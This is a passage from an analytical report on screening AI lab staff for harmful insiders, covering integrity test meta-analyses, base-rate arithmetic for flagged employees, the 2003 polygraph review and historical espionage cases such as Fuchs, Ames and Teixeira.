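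Most of the lies in those experiments had low stakes, and a frightened liar may be easier to detect. But a trained agent has rehearsed, and an honest candidate who badly wants the job can be nervous too. An interviewer who asks for checkable details, such as who supervised a project and when it ended, doesn't have to rely on the candidate's demeanor.

The same problem affects "values" or "culture" interviews, in which a lab asks candidates what they think about AI risk or why they want to work on safety. Labs publish their missions and safety policies, so a candidate can learn the expected answers in an evening. None of the reviews above tested whether such interviews predict loyalty. If interviewers chat about values and report whether the candidate "gets it", the figures for unstructured interviews are the nearest guide. A lab could do better by asking about past conduct and scoring the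 answers. For example, it could ask, "Tell me about a time you disagreed with a decision about safety or security. What did you do next?"

AI interviewers could make the questioning more consistent. In a 2025 field experiment called *Voice AI in Firms*, the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers, and 17 per cent more applicants were in the job a month later, partly because more had received offers.

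The results suggest that an AI can gather the information a recruiter needs to hire for a routine job. They don't show that it can identify someone who intends to steal, because staying in a job for a month is very different from keeping a secret for years, and an infiltrator would probably stay too.

### The dispute over honesty tests

Ones and colleagues carried out *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993) for a US defence centre that researches personnel security. They collected 665 correlations covering more than 576,000 data points, partly by contacting the publishers of all 43 integrity tests known to be in use in the United States. The tests' average validity for predicting counterproductive work behaviour, the research term for misconduct at work, was 0.47.

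That average mixes very different kinds of study. In some, employees took the test and admitted their own misconduct at about the same time. For overt tests and general misconduct, the corrected correlation in such studies was 0.99, which is hard to take seriously as a forecast. Someone who admits on the test to having stolen will presumably admit it again on the next form, and a careful liar will deny it on both, so the two answers agree either way.

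Ones and colleagues therefore regard a smaller set of studies as the best guide for hiring. These studies tested job applicants and later gathered evidence of any misconduct from company records, supervisors or other outside sources. Nearly two decades later, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) analyzed 104 studies that met stricter standards. The table compares the results.

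| Review | What the test predicted | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Ones and colleagues | Misconduct of all kinds, outside evidence, overt tests | 0.39 |
| Ones and colleagues | Misconduct of all kinds, outside evidence, personality-based tests | 0.29 |
| Ones and colleagues | Theft alone, outside evidence, overt tests | 0.13 |
| Van Iddekinge and colleagues | Misconduct, all measures together | 0.32 |
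| Van Iddekinge and colleagues | Misconduct that employees reported themselves | 0.42 |
| Van Iddekinge and colleagues | Misconduct in employee records | 0.15 |
| Van Iddekinge and colleagues | Misconduct that other people reported | 0.11 |

Records of misconduct miss everyone who wasn't caught, which lowers the correlation with test scores, while self-reports raise it because people tend to answer the test and the self-report consistently, whether or not they are honest. Ones and colleagues defend self-reports by citing research on young offenders, whose admissions had a correlation of about 0.5 with what they had actually done. They also calculated that even if theft records were very unreliable, correcting for this would raise the weak correlation for theft only from 0.13 to 0.20.

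Reported validity also varies with who did the research. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found an average validity of 0.27 for job performance in studies written by a test's publisher, compared with 0.12 in independent studies. Publishers may run better studies of their own tests, but they also have an obvious reason not to publish disappointing ones.

The original team replied in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012) that the new analysis used only part of the available data. Test publishers said in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012) that the results confirmed the tests are meaningfully related to misconduct. They blamed the study's more cautious conclusions on its limited scope.

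In *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), Van Iddekinge's team replied that only about 30 per cent of the older studies they could obtain met their standards. Some of the excluded types of study gave suspiciously high figures. For example, those involving the polygraph, a lie detector whose own accuracy is in doubt, reached 0.80.

Sackett and Schmitt (2012) tried to reconcile the two reviews in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, but couldn't. For job performance, the best studies in each review covered about 7,000 applicants, yet after Sackett and colleagues' adjustments, one review gives a validity of 0.44 and the other 0.18. The revised figure of 0.31 in the first table is the average of these two. Many of the older studies were unpublished company documents that outsiders can't inspect,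 so the disagreement may never be resolved.

The two reviews are closer on the outcomes that matter most to a lab. The older review's 0.13 for theft is nearly the same as the newer one's 0.15 for misconduct in employee records, though they don't measure quite the same thing. The reviews differ mainly on general misconduct as judged by outside evidence, where the older figures are two to three times higher. A lab that bought such a test should plan for a figure between 0.15 and 0.3, though it could be higher.

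Ones and colleagues found that honesty tests predicted misconduct better in complex jobs (validity 0.68) than in simple ones (0.43), which looks encouraging for labs. But the figure for complex jobs rests on 21 correlations from 2,246 people and doesn't separate self-reports from outside evidence. The researchers hadn't expected the difference and called their explanation for it "purely speculative".

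### What about faking?

Anyone can tell what an overt honesty test is measuring, so applicants could fake their answers. Ones and colleagues argue that faking doesn't seem to ruin the tests, because the tests still predicted how applicants behaved, even though applicants have every reason to fake.

That is a fair answer for a shop hiring thousands of cashiers, because most people fake only a little, some don't fake at all, and the scores are still informative on average. But a few skilled people could fake perfectly and barely change the correlation, since they would be a handful among thousands. There are also signs of distortion in the data. When people took an overt test and reported their own general misconduct at about the same time, the correlation between the two was 0.46 among applicants, less than half the figure for employees. Ones and colleagues think this is because applicants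 were less willing to admit misconduct.

### A validity of 0.3 in people

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lab, all of them take a test with a validity of 0.3, and the lab rejects the 200 with the lowest scores. If the lab had instead hired all 1,000, how many of the 100 who behaved worst would have been among those 200?

If test scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve, the test works equally well across the whole range, and its true validity among this lab's applicants is 0.3, the lab would reject about 37 of the worst 100, compared with 20 if it rejected the same number of applicants at random. The other 63 would pass, and the lab would also turn away 163 people who weren't among the worst 100.

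| Validity | Closest finding | Worst 100 rejected | Others rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drawing names from a hat | 20 | 180 |
| 0.13 | Overt tests and theft | 27 | 173 |
| 0.15 | Integrity tests and employee records | 28 | 172 |
| 0.30 | Integrity tests and misconduct, all measures | 37 | 163 |
| 0.39 | Overt tests and misconduct, outside evidence | 43 | 157 |

Removing 37 of the worst-behaved people instead of 20 could help a large employer a good deal, because fewer thefts and absences add up. It would help a lab protecting model weights less, because 63 of the worst-behaved people could still be on its staff, and one person is enough to copy the weights.

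Combining tools improves predictions of job performance. Sackett and colleagues calculate that the best weighted sum of six common measures, including a structured interview and an integrity test, would have a validity of 0.61. The integrity test gets the second-largest weight, after the interview, so it seems to add something the other measures miss. Sackett and colleagues give no such combined figure for misconduct.

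### Petty misconduct and betrayal

The misconduct in these studies was mostly ordinary: lateness, absence, drug use, broken rules and stolen cash or stock. Ones and colleagues found that overt tests predicted general disruptiveness better than theft, though they were designed to predict theft. The researchers suspect that the tests really measure conscientiousness, or how careful, dependable and responsible a person is.

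That makes the tests reasonable for finding careless employees but poor for finding spies. An intelligence service placing an agent in a lab would want someone punctual, careful and good at following instructions, and such a person would score high. The service could also buy the test and let the agent practise.

An employee whom an outsider recruits after three years in the job had nothing to hide when they took the honesty test. At most, the test could detect a lasting trait that makes a person easier to recruit, and the outcomes in these reviews were too ordinary to show whether it does.

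Misconduct is also harder to predict when it stems from conviction. An employee who leaks weights because they believe no company should control such a system may never have stolen anything. They might answer an honesty test sincerely and score well, because they consider the leak the honest thing to do.

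## How many innocent people does a test flag when bad insiders are rare?

The honesty test in the last example was meant to identify the worst-behaved tenth of applicants. People who would steal model weights are presumably much rarer. The rarer they are, the larger the share of innocent people among those a test flags, even if the test is far better than any in the previous section.

### From a flag to a probability

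Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff and five of them are harmful insiders, a base rate of 0.1 per cent. The lab screens everyone with a test that has 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity. The test flags four of the five insiders. It also flags a tenth of the 4,995 harmless staff, or about 500 people. Only four of the roughly 504 people flagged are harmful, or 0.8 per cent.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer for any set of figures:

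P = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·(1 − c))

- P is the chance that a flagged person is harmful.
- b is the base rate, here 0.001.
- s is the sensitivity, here 0.8.
- c is the specificity, here 0.9.

Before the test, the odds that a given employee is harmful are 5 to 4,995, or 1 to 999. The test flags 80 per cent of harmful people and 10 per cent of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by eight, to 8 to 999. A flag is real evidence, but a flagged employee is still very unlikely to be harmful. Failing the honesty test would only roughly double the odds, because that test rejected 37 per cent of the worst-behaved applicants and 18 per cent of everyone else.

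### Adding a second test

The lab could give the 504 flagged people a second test and act only on those who fail both. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, about three insiders and 50 innocent people would fail both, so 6 per cent of that group would be harmful. But about two of the five insiders would escape, instead of one.

If the lab instead flagged anyone who failed *either* test, it would catch nearly all five insiders but also flag about 950 innocent people.

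Two tests usually make related mistakes. An engineer's relatives abroad and recent divorce might worry both the investigator who reads her file and the psychologist who interviews her. Suppose the second test flags 90 per cent of the insiders who failed the first, but also half of the innocent people instead of a tenth. About 250 innocent people and three or four insiders would then fail both, so only 1.4 per cent of those flagged would be insiders. If the tests made exactly the same mistakes, the same 504 people would fail both, and the lab would learn nothing from the second test.

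A second check is therefore most useful when it uses a different kind of evidence. After a worrying interview, the lab will probably learn more by checking which files the person has opened than by interviewing them again.

Nobody knows the true base rate at AI labs, so the table repeats the calculation for rates ten times higher and ten times lower. It gives the chance that a flagged person is harmful.

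| Harmful insiders | One test | Two independent tests | Two tests that share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.5% | 39% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 6% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.6% | 0.14% |

Even governments struggle to estimate how rare bad insiders are. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by an American scientific advisory body, suggests starting with the 139 Americans charged with spying between 1940 and 1994. An analyst would add guesses for spies who were caught in secret or never caught, then divide by the number of people with access to important secrets. The National Research Council thought the share of US security agency employees who posed a major security threat was almost certainly far below 1 per cent. AI labs don't even have a public count of known cases.

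The rate also depends on what the lab is looking for. If one employee in ten is careless with confidential files, about 47 per cent of the people flagged by an equally accurate test for carelessness would be careless. Testing a narrower group of suspects also helps. If one of the only 20 people who could open a file has leaked it, the base rate in that group is 5 per cent, and a flagged person has about a 30 per cent chance of being the leaker.

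### The 2003 review of the polygraph

The polygraph is a useful test case because governments have used it for decades to look for spies among their own staff. It records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while a person answers yes-or-no questions. In the most common version, the examiner includes some questions that would make almost anyone uneasy, and counts stronger reactions to the questions that matter than to these as signs of lying.

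The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, commissioned the review. The National Research Council used 57 studies to estimate the polygraph's accuracy. All 57 concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four went on to ask general questions like those used in screening. The reviewers found just one field study of real job applicants, and it was flawed. Most of the relevant research fell below the standard that American science agencies normally require for funding.

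The review measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen liar will look more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The median in the National Research Council's laboratory data was 0.86, and the reviewers expected real-life screening to be less accurate. They still assumed 0.90 when they calculated what would happen if 10,000 employees, including ten spies, took the test.

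| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 | 5% |

The lenient setting classifies more than 99.5 per cent of people correctly, but an agency that skipped the test and trusted everybody would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Passing on the lenient setting lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from 0.1 to 0.08 per cent. The National Research Council found that many officials nevertheless believed a pass "cleared" a person, and it worried that they would relax other precautions as a result.

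The same machine can be much more useful in a criminal investigation. The reviewers considered a test with an accuracy index of 0.80, set to catch half the liars. If half the suspects in a case are guilty, 81 per cent of those who fail will be guilty. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, only 0.4 per cent of those who fail will be spies.

The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. If agencies used it anyway, a failed test should lead to an investigation, and nobody should lose their job because of the test alone. The council also warned that a well-resourced spy might learn to control the reactions the machine records, and known spies have passed polygraphs.

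Later research hasn't settled how accurate the polygraph is. Gougler, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Validated Techniques*, put accuracy at 85 per cent for tests that cover several issues at once, as screening tests usually do. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, pooled 138 datasets and found a sensitivity of about 88 per cent and a specificity of about 84 per cent. They doubted the pooled figures because the studies scored the test differently. They also excluded broad screening of job applicants. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, argue that research has improved little since 2003 and that the review's main conclusions still stand.

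The dispute makes little difference for screening. Even with the favourable figures from either Gougler and colleagues or Honts and colleagues, a lab with five harmful insiders among 5,000 staff would flag at least 750 innocent people. About 0.6 per cent of those flagged would be harmful.

### Deterrence and confessions

Agencies that kept the polygraph have defended it partly for the information that examinations uncover. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* describes an earlier inquiry in which the CIA cited classified research on the test's accuracy. Officials who decided clearances at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, cared more about what people admitted during the examination than about the test result. Security officials in several agencies also told the National Research Council that the examinations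 uncovered more disqualifying behaviour than background checks did.

If someone admits to selling secrets and investigators confirm it, the case against them no longer depends on the polygraph's accuracy or on the base rate. Spies might also be less likely to apply if they believe the polygraph works. The National Research Council accepted that both effects were plausible, but it found little research on deterrence and no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with a fake one they believe is real.

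Pressing people for confessions can also produce false ones. Honts and colleagues, who generally defend the test, report an analysis of the FBI's scoring policy, which treated unclear results as signs of lying. Under that policy, 83 per cent of innocent people tested would face interrogation and some risk of a false confession. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers involved were in effect suspended, sometimes for years.

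The Department of Energy moved closer to the review's advice in 2006, when it stopped screening people by polygraph without a specific cause, apart from some random tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, this cut the number of people the department expected to test from over 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500. An American AI lab could learn from this change but probably couldn't copy the programme, because federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff.

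### When is a flag worth acting on?

A 0.8 per cent chance that someone is harmful may be too small to justify one response and large enough to justify another. Let B be the loss a lab prevents by acting against a harmful person, and C the cost of doing the same to a harmless one. On average, acting is worthwhile if P·B is greater than (1 − P)·C, which means:

P > C / (B + C)

Suppose a harmful insider would cost the lab $50 million on average. An investigation costs $30,000 and has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a harmful insider. Restricting someone's access costs $50,000 in lost work and prevents 90 per cent of the damage. Dismissing them costs $500,000, mostly in lost expertise and the search for a replacement, and prevents all of it. These figures are invented to show how the threshold moves.

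| Response | Cost if the person is harmless | Loss prevented if harmful | Worthwhile if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | $30,000 | $25 million | 0.12% |
| Narrow access | $50,000 | $45 million | 0.11% |
| Dismiss instead of narrowing access | $450,000 extra | $5 million extra | 8.3% |

Before any test, the chance that an employee is harmful is 0.1 per cent, which is just too low for any of these steps. One flag raises it to 0.8 per cent, enough to justify an investigation or narrower access but only about a tenth of what dismissal requires. Failing two independent tests raises it to 6 per cent, which is still too low for dismissal. The threshold for dismissal is so high because narrowing access already prevents most of the damage for a tenth of the cost. The lab can also restore someone's access if an investigation clears them, whereas a dismissed engineer may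 already be working for a competitor.

Stolen weights could cost far more than $50 million. If the loss were $1 billion, the threshold for dismissal would fall to 0.45 per cent, and on these figures the lab should dismiss all 504 flagged people. But dismissing a tenth of its staff at once would surely raise the cost per person. It would be more sensible to remove all their access to the weights while investigators look into them. If that prevented 99.5 per cent of the damage and cost about as much as narrowing access, the threshold for dismissal would return to 8.3 per cent.

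The harm to an employer also depends on who fails the test. The National Research Council notes that turning away an applicant usually hurts an employer less than losing a trained employee, so it can make sense to screen applicants more strictly. That is less true where suitable people are scarce. The council contrasts a nuclear physicist with an airport baggage screener, and a leading AI researcher is more like the physicist.

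They also advised against using such calculations to set polygraph policy, because nobody has a sound way to weigh staff morale against a slightly better chance of catching a spy. A lab should likewise use them only to check whether a response is far out of proportion to the evidence, not to set a cut-off to the nearest per cent.

### Does an overall impression avoid the problem?

Bayes' rule applies to a manager's hunch just as it does to a questionnaire, so unstructured judgment also produces false positives. They can be easy to miss because a manager who goes by instinct doesn't produce a list of 504 suspects, and nobody has measured the sensitivity or specificity of the hunch.

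In the lie-detection experiments in the previous section, people recognised 47 per cent of lies and wrongly doubted 39 per cent of true statements. If interviewers asked all 5,000 staff about their intentions and did equally well, they would suspect roughly two of the five harmful insiders and 1,950 innocent people. The chance that a suspect was harmful would be about 0.12 per cent, hardly higher than the 0.1 per cent chance for any employee before the interview.

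Real managers suspect far fewer people than that. Their judgment probably works like the lenient polygraph setting, raising few false alarms and missing most insiders. Some of the false alarms also go unrecorded, as when an interviewer rejects a candidate because something "felt off" and the candidate, who never learns of the suspicion, can't answer it. A written test's mistakes are easier to count and challenge.

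The same problem can go unnoticed in the final step of a structured process. The National Research Council found no written standard at the Department of Energy or any other agency for combining a polygraph result with the rest of a person's file. When the council asked for the department's manual, officials first said that it was for official use only and later that they were still preparing it. Examiners followed a detailed procedure to produce the polygraph charts, but the decision about the person afterwards apparently depended on informal judgment.

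Managers' reports of specific conduct can be more useful than their impressions. Suppose one in ten harmful insiders would at some point copy restricted files to a personal drive at night, but only one in 10,000 harmless employees would. Seeing someone do it would multiply the odds that the person is harmful by 1,000, raising the probability from 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent. This sign has a sensitivity of only 10 per cent, but it is still much stronger evidence than failing the 80 per cent sensitive test, because harmless employees almost never show it.

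## What do spy cases among security-cleared staff show?

Governments check people's backgrounds before giving them a *security clearance*, which is official permission to see secrets. A few people who passed later spied, leaked or, in one disputed case, committed murder. Investigators then went through their personnel files, bank statements and psychiatric records. These histories show what employers knew and when, which a correlation between test scores and misconduct can't show.

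### Klaus Fuchs and the atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who joined the Communist Party as a student and fled to Britain in 1933, after the Nazis took power. In 1934 the German consul in Bristol told the local police that Fuchs was a communist. MI5, Britain's security service, had the report on file in 1941, when the physicist Rudolf Peierls hired Fuchs for secret work on an atomic bomb. MI5 gave it little weight, partly because it came from the Nazis. The government also badly needed physicists.

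Within months, Fuchs had offered to spy for Soviet intelligence. He later said he decided to do so once he learned what the work was for. If that is true, he did not take the job in order to spy, although he had held the beliefs behind that decision for years.

Britain made the physicist Klaus Fuchs a citizen in 1942 and sent him to the United States in 1943. The Americans accepted British assurances about him instead of making their own checks. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the atomic bomb, colleagues found him quiet and hard-working, and some trusted him to look after their children. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier the design of the plutonium bomb.

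After the war he became a senior scientist at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. MI5 looked at his file again, and at least one officer argued that he might be a spy. The service monitored his post and telephone for a few months, found nothing and let him keep working. Codebreakers exposed him in 1949, when they read parts of wartime Soviet cables that pointed to him. He confessed to an MI5 interrogator in January 1950.

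MI5 had information that Fuchs was a communist but gave it much less weight than his colleagues' good opinion of him. A fixed rule against employing known communists would have kept him out. It would probably also have excluded Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos, who had communist friends and relatives and lost his clearance in 1954, although nobody had shown that he spied.

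### Aldrich Ames and the CIA

Ames joined the CIA, where his father had worked, in 1962. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) reports that he had a severe alcohol problem and a record of alcohol-related violations from before and after he joined. In 1976 he left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train. While stationed in Mexico City in the early 1980s, he got into a loud, drunken argument with a Cuban official at a diplomatic reception.

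The CIA responded by giving Aldrich Ames a little counselling. In 1983 it put him in charge of counterintelligence for its Soviet operations, which gave him access to the names of its Soviet agents. In April 1985, short of money after separating from his first wife, he offered to sell secrets to the Soviet embassy in Washington. He eventually received about $2.5 million, and the Soviet Union executed around ten of the people he had betrayed.

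In 1989 a colleague reported that Ames was living far beyond his salary. He had paid $540,000 in cash for a house while earning less than $70,000 a year. The investigator who took up the report was soon busy with a training course and other work. Officials also found it plausible that the money came from the family of Ames's second wife, who was Colombian. Ames passed polygraph examinations in 1986 and 1991.

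The breakthrough in the investigation of Aldrich Ames came in 1992, when CIA investigators compared the dates of his bank deposits and his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. Large deposits tended to follow the meetings. The FBI opened a case in 1993 and arrested him in February 1994.

His colleague's suspicion was more useful than the polygraph because investigators could check the basis for it. It still took more than four years to lead to an arrest, and for much of that time nobody was responsible for following it up.

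### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland from 1980. In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores that killed five people and made 17 others ill. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court ever tested the case against him. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that he had carried out the attacks alone.

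The Army seems to have known little about him when it hired him. A panel of behavioural experts read his psychiatric records with a court's permission and reported in 2011 that he already had a long history of mental illness by 1980, and that he had been obsessed with a women's student society and had broken into its houses. The panel thought this history would have kept him from holding a clearance if the Army had known about it, and that the Army could have found out by following up his medical forms.

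In 2000 he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman, and he emailed a former colleague about his own paranoid thoughts. He kept his access to anthrax throughout. His doctors, colleagues and employer each knew of some warning signs, but nobody put them together.

Genetic tests led the FBI to Ivins by matching the spores in the letters to a flask in his care. Laboratory records also showed that he had worked unusual night hours before the letters went out. But more than 100 other people had access to the flask or to samples from it, and some colleagues doubted that he could have made the powder unnoticed. In 2011, the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the source of the spores. The FBI had also suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill, for years before the government exonerated him and paid him about $5.8 million.

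Because Ivins's guilt is disputed, the case is poor evidence of what a dangerous scientist looks like. The panel also knew what the FBI believed before it read his records, which would make old symptoms look more ominous. Its criticism of the Army is stronger, because a laboratory that collects medical forms and doesn't follow up on them has a problem even if Ivins was innocent.

### Jack Teixeira and the chat group

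Teixeira joined the Massachusetts Air National Guard, a part-time reserve of the US Air Force, in 2019. The year before, his high school had suspended him after a classmate heard him talk about weapons and threats, and the local police had refused him a firearms permit over the incident. He still got a top secret clearance in 2021. He maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit and could use them to read far more than his job required.

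In 2022 he began posting secret material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, to friends on Discord, an online chat service. In September a colleague saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and his superiors told him to stop. In October they told him to stop looking into intelligence unrelated to his work. In January 2023 someone saw him doing this again.

His superiors put some of this in writing, but the warnings stayed inside the unit. The Air Force's inspector general found that some members had deliberately withheld details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. If any of them had reported everything they knew, the leaks might have ended months earlier. The leaks ended in April 2023, after members of the chat group spread the documents and newspapers noticed them. The FBI arrested Teixeira within days, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

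A written rule could have suspended Teixeira's access by October 2022 without anyone having to judge his character. The rule would suspend a person's access after a second warning about classified material, until security staff had looked into it.

Martin and Mercer observe that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them, and a British case shows that a person may need little access to start with. NPSA's *If you have people, you have an Insider Risk* describes David Smith, who became a security guard at the British embassy in Berlin in 2016 and had only low-level access. His wife moved back to Ukraine, he became depressed and drank heavily, and he grew hostile to the British government. The pandemic then left the building nearly empty, making sensitive papers much easier to reach. He passed colleagues' names and home addresses to Russia, and the embassy spent more than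 £800,000 on new security.

### Counting the known cases

Researchers have also studied larger sets of cases, because four dramatic ones can't show how most insiders begin. In 2013 CPNI, as NPSA was then called, published a study of just over 120 cases. According to NPSA, the study defined an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. That definition covers fraud and sabotage as well as spying, so a clerk who sold customer records could count alongside an agent of a foreign state.

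About 6 per cent of the 120 cases, or roughly seven people, involved deliberate infiltrators. More than three-quarters involved people who meant no harm when they joined but whose loyalties changed later. The study is good evidence that a check at hiring isn't enough, but it includes far too few infiltrators to show what they have in common.

The US Defense Department founded PERSEREC, its research centre for personnel security, in 1986 after discovering that a Navy radioman, John Walker, had spied for about 20 years. PERSEREC's largest published count, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209 American citizens. It includes people who only attempted espionage and some who were never convicted despite clear evidence. Most cases are spying in the ordinary sense, but the count also includes leaks to the press, theft of trade secrets and illegal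 exports. The table groups people by when their activity began.

| Clearance when the spying began | 1947–79 | 1980–89 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret, including the most restricted material | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Secret or confidential | 13 | 19 | 11 |
| None | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| Unknown | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Of the 209 spies, 138, or about two-thirds, held a clearance when they began spying. That proves only that vetting lets some spies through. Cleared people have access to secrets, so they would make up most of the list even if vetting were excellent.

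The 62 spies without a clearance are also relevant to labs, because 21 of them had an accomplice with access and another ten relied on secrets they remembered from an earlier job.

About half of the people who began spying after 1990 were 40 or older, so many had probably passed their first background check long before. About 60 per cent volunteered. Family or friends recruited two-fifths of the others, and foreign intelligence services recruited the rest. Money was a motive for only 28 per cent, down from 45 per cent in the 1980s. Since 68 per cent received no payment, comparing their bank deposits, as investigators did to catch Ames, would have revealed nothing about most of them.

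Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer, was one of the late starters. In 2011, when he was 59 and working as a contractor for the US Pacific Command with a top secret clearance, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student. He was required to report foreign contacts, but he listed her on the form under a masculine version of her name. He then emailed her classified information. Everyone with his clearance had to answer the same questions, but the procedure depended on truthful answers.

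The list also includes real infiltrators, some of whom went undetected for many years. Marta Velazquez, a graduate student already working for Cuban intelligence, recruited her fellow student Ana Montes in 1984. The next year they travelled to Cuba on false passports for training that included practice polygraphs. Montes became the top Cuba specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the FBI did not arrest her until 2001. Cuban intelligence told Walter Kendall Myers to look for a job with access to secrets, and he then made a career at the State Department. He and his wife spied for about 30 years.

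Another PERSEREC study, *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), examined 83 cases in which people took information or other resources from the Defense Department between 1985 and 2017. These people fitted no single demographic profile, but many had behaved in similar worrying ways beforehand. This is a reason to watch how staff behave instead of looking for a type of person.

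### The critical path

The critical-path model is the best-known attempt to draw a general account from such histories, and New Zealand's security service uses it in its guidance. Shaw and Sellers name its four elements, roughly in the order they tend to build up: predispositions (such as a history of breaking rules or ties to rivals), stressors (such as a bereavement or debt), concerning behaviour (such as security violations or unreported foreign travel) and a problematic response by the organisation.

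Ames fits this well. He was drinking before he joined, his separation left him short of money, and he had the incidents with the briefcase and the Cuban official, yet the CIA promoted him. Chelsea Manning, who gave a huge collection of US military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks in 2010, is one of the examples in the original article. After she had a violent episode and was demoted, the Army took away her weapon but let her keep her access to secrets.

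An organisation can also err by treating staff harshly. One company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages, and several years later he attacked its computers. He said he did it because security staff had treated him rudely and humiliated him. In a later account of the model, Shaw adds "crime scripts", which accompany the hostile act.

Fuchs fits the model badly. He had suspect political ties, but his colleagues saw little that worried them, and he had no obvious grievance at work. The original article asserts that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". A lab that believed this would be slow to suspect a calm, well-liked employee with strong convictions.

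The model also fits other cases too easily. Stressors include both positive and negative events, and almost everybody has had some of each in the past few years. Doing nothing and acting too abruptly both count as problematic responses. After an attack, an investigator can nearly always find something to put under each heading.

### How far has anyone tested it?

The support comes mostly from counts of past cases. Shaw and Sellers cite a study in which 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. In another, 92 per cent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review or a stressful environment, before they gave secrets to a foreign government. Shaw and Sellers cite an unpublished manuscript from 2010 as evidence that the elements appear in roughly the expected order. They propose that investigators could score each element and add up the points,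 but they call the science of judging security risks "in its infancy" and say that its ability to predict harmful acts is not well established.

The Defense Department considered using the first element to screen applicants. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019), a PERSEREC report, draws on a review of the unclassified literature and interviews with nine experts in psychological assessment. Its preface calls the model descriptive rather than predictive. Few studies have psychological data on insiders, and those that do often assess people after the event or describe a single case.

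The reviewers still thought there was "solid evidence" that predispositions are related to the risk of an attack, which seems generous given those weaknesses. But they considered it premature to screen every applicant. They recommended starting with the highest-risk jobs and doing further assessments when a colleague or supervisor reports a concern. They also suggested studying ordinary workplace misconduct, because it is common enough to measure.

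A better test would compare the files of known insiders with those of loyal colleagues who did the same jobs. People who didn't know which files belonged to insiders would score both sets, using only what the employer had recorded before the betrayal. If the insiders didn't score clearly higher, the model would have failed. Researchers could then score current staff and follow them for years, although with so few insiders they might wait decades for an answer.

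### Loyal colleagues and uncaught spies

Although 20 of the 24 spies had difficulties with alcohol, an employee with such difficulties would still be very unlikely to be a harmful insider at the previous section's lab, which has five among 5,000 staff. If the same share of those insiders, 83 per cent, had difficulties with alcohol, that would be about four of the five. If one in ten harmless employees did too, that would add about 500 people, and the chance that a given employee with such difficulties was an insider would be 0.8 per cent. If one in four did, it would be 0.3 per cent. Without a figure for harmless employees in similar jobs, nobody can say which is closer.

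Nine of the 24 spies said they drank more while they were spying, so the spying may have caused some of their drinking. The bad experiences at work are even less informative. If 80 per cent of loyal staff had one over the same period, finding one in a person's file would raise the odds that they are an insider by only 15 per cent.

The collections also leave out spies who were never caught, so traits that make spies easier to catch will be too common in them. Suppose that half of all staff drink heavily, and so do half of 100 spies. If investigators catch 60 per cent of the spies who drink heavily but only 20 per cent of the others, they will catch 30 heavy drinkers and ten others. Three-quarters of the known spies will then be heavy drinkers, although heavy drinkers were no more likely to spy.

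The same arithmetic applies to infiltrators, who have usually prepared more carefully than someone who turns in anger. If they are a quarter as likely to be caught as other insiders, a 6 per cent share of known cases would mean that about 20 per cent of all insiders are infiltrators. The long careers of Montes and Myers are another reason not to treat infiltration as negligible.

People whom vetting rejected or deterred from applying are missing from the case files too. If vetting stopped nine out of ten would-be spies, the files would contain only the tenth, and a reader could easily conclude that vetting never works. An agency can't work out how many spies it stopped by counting rejections, because most of the people it rejects would never have spied.

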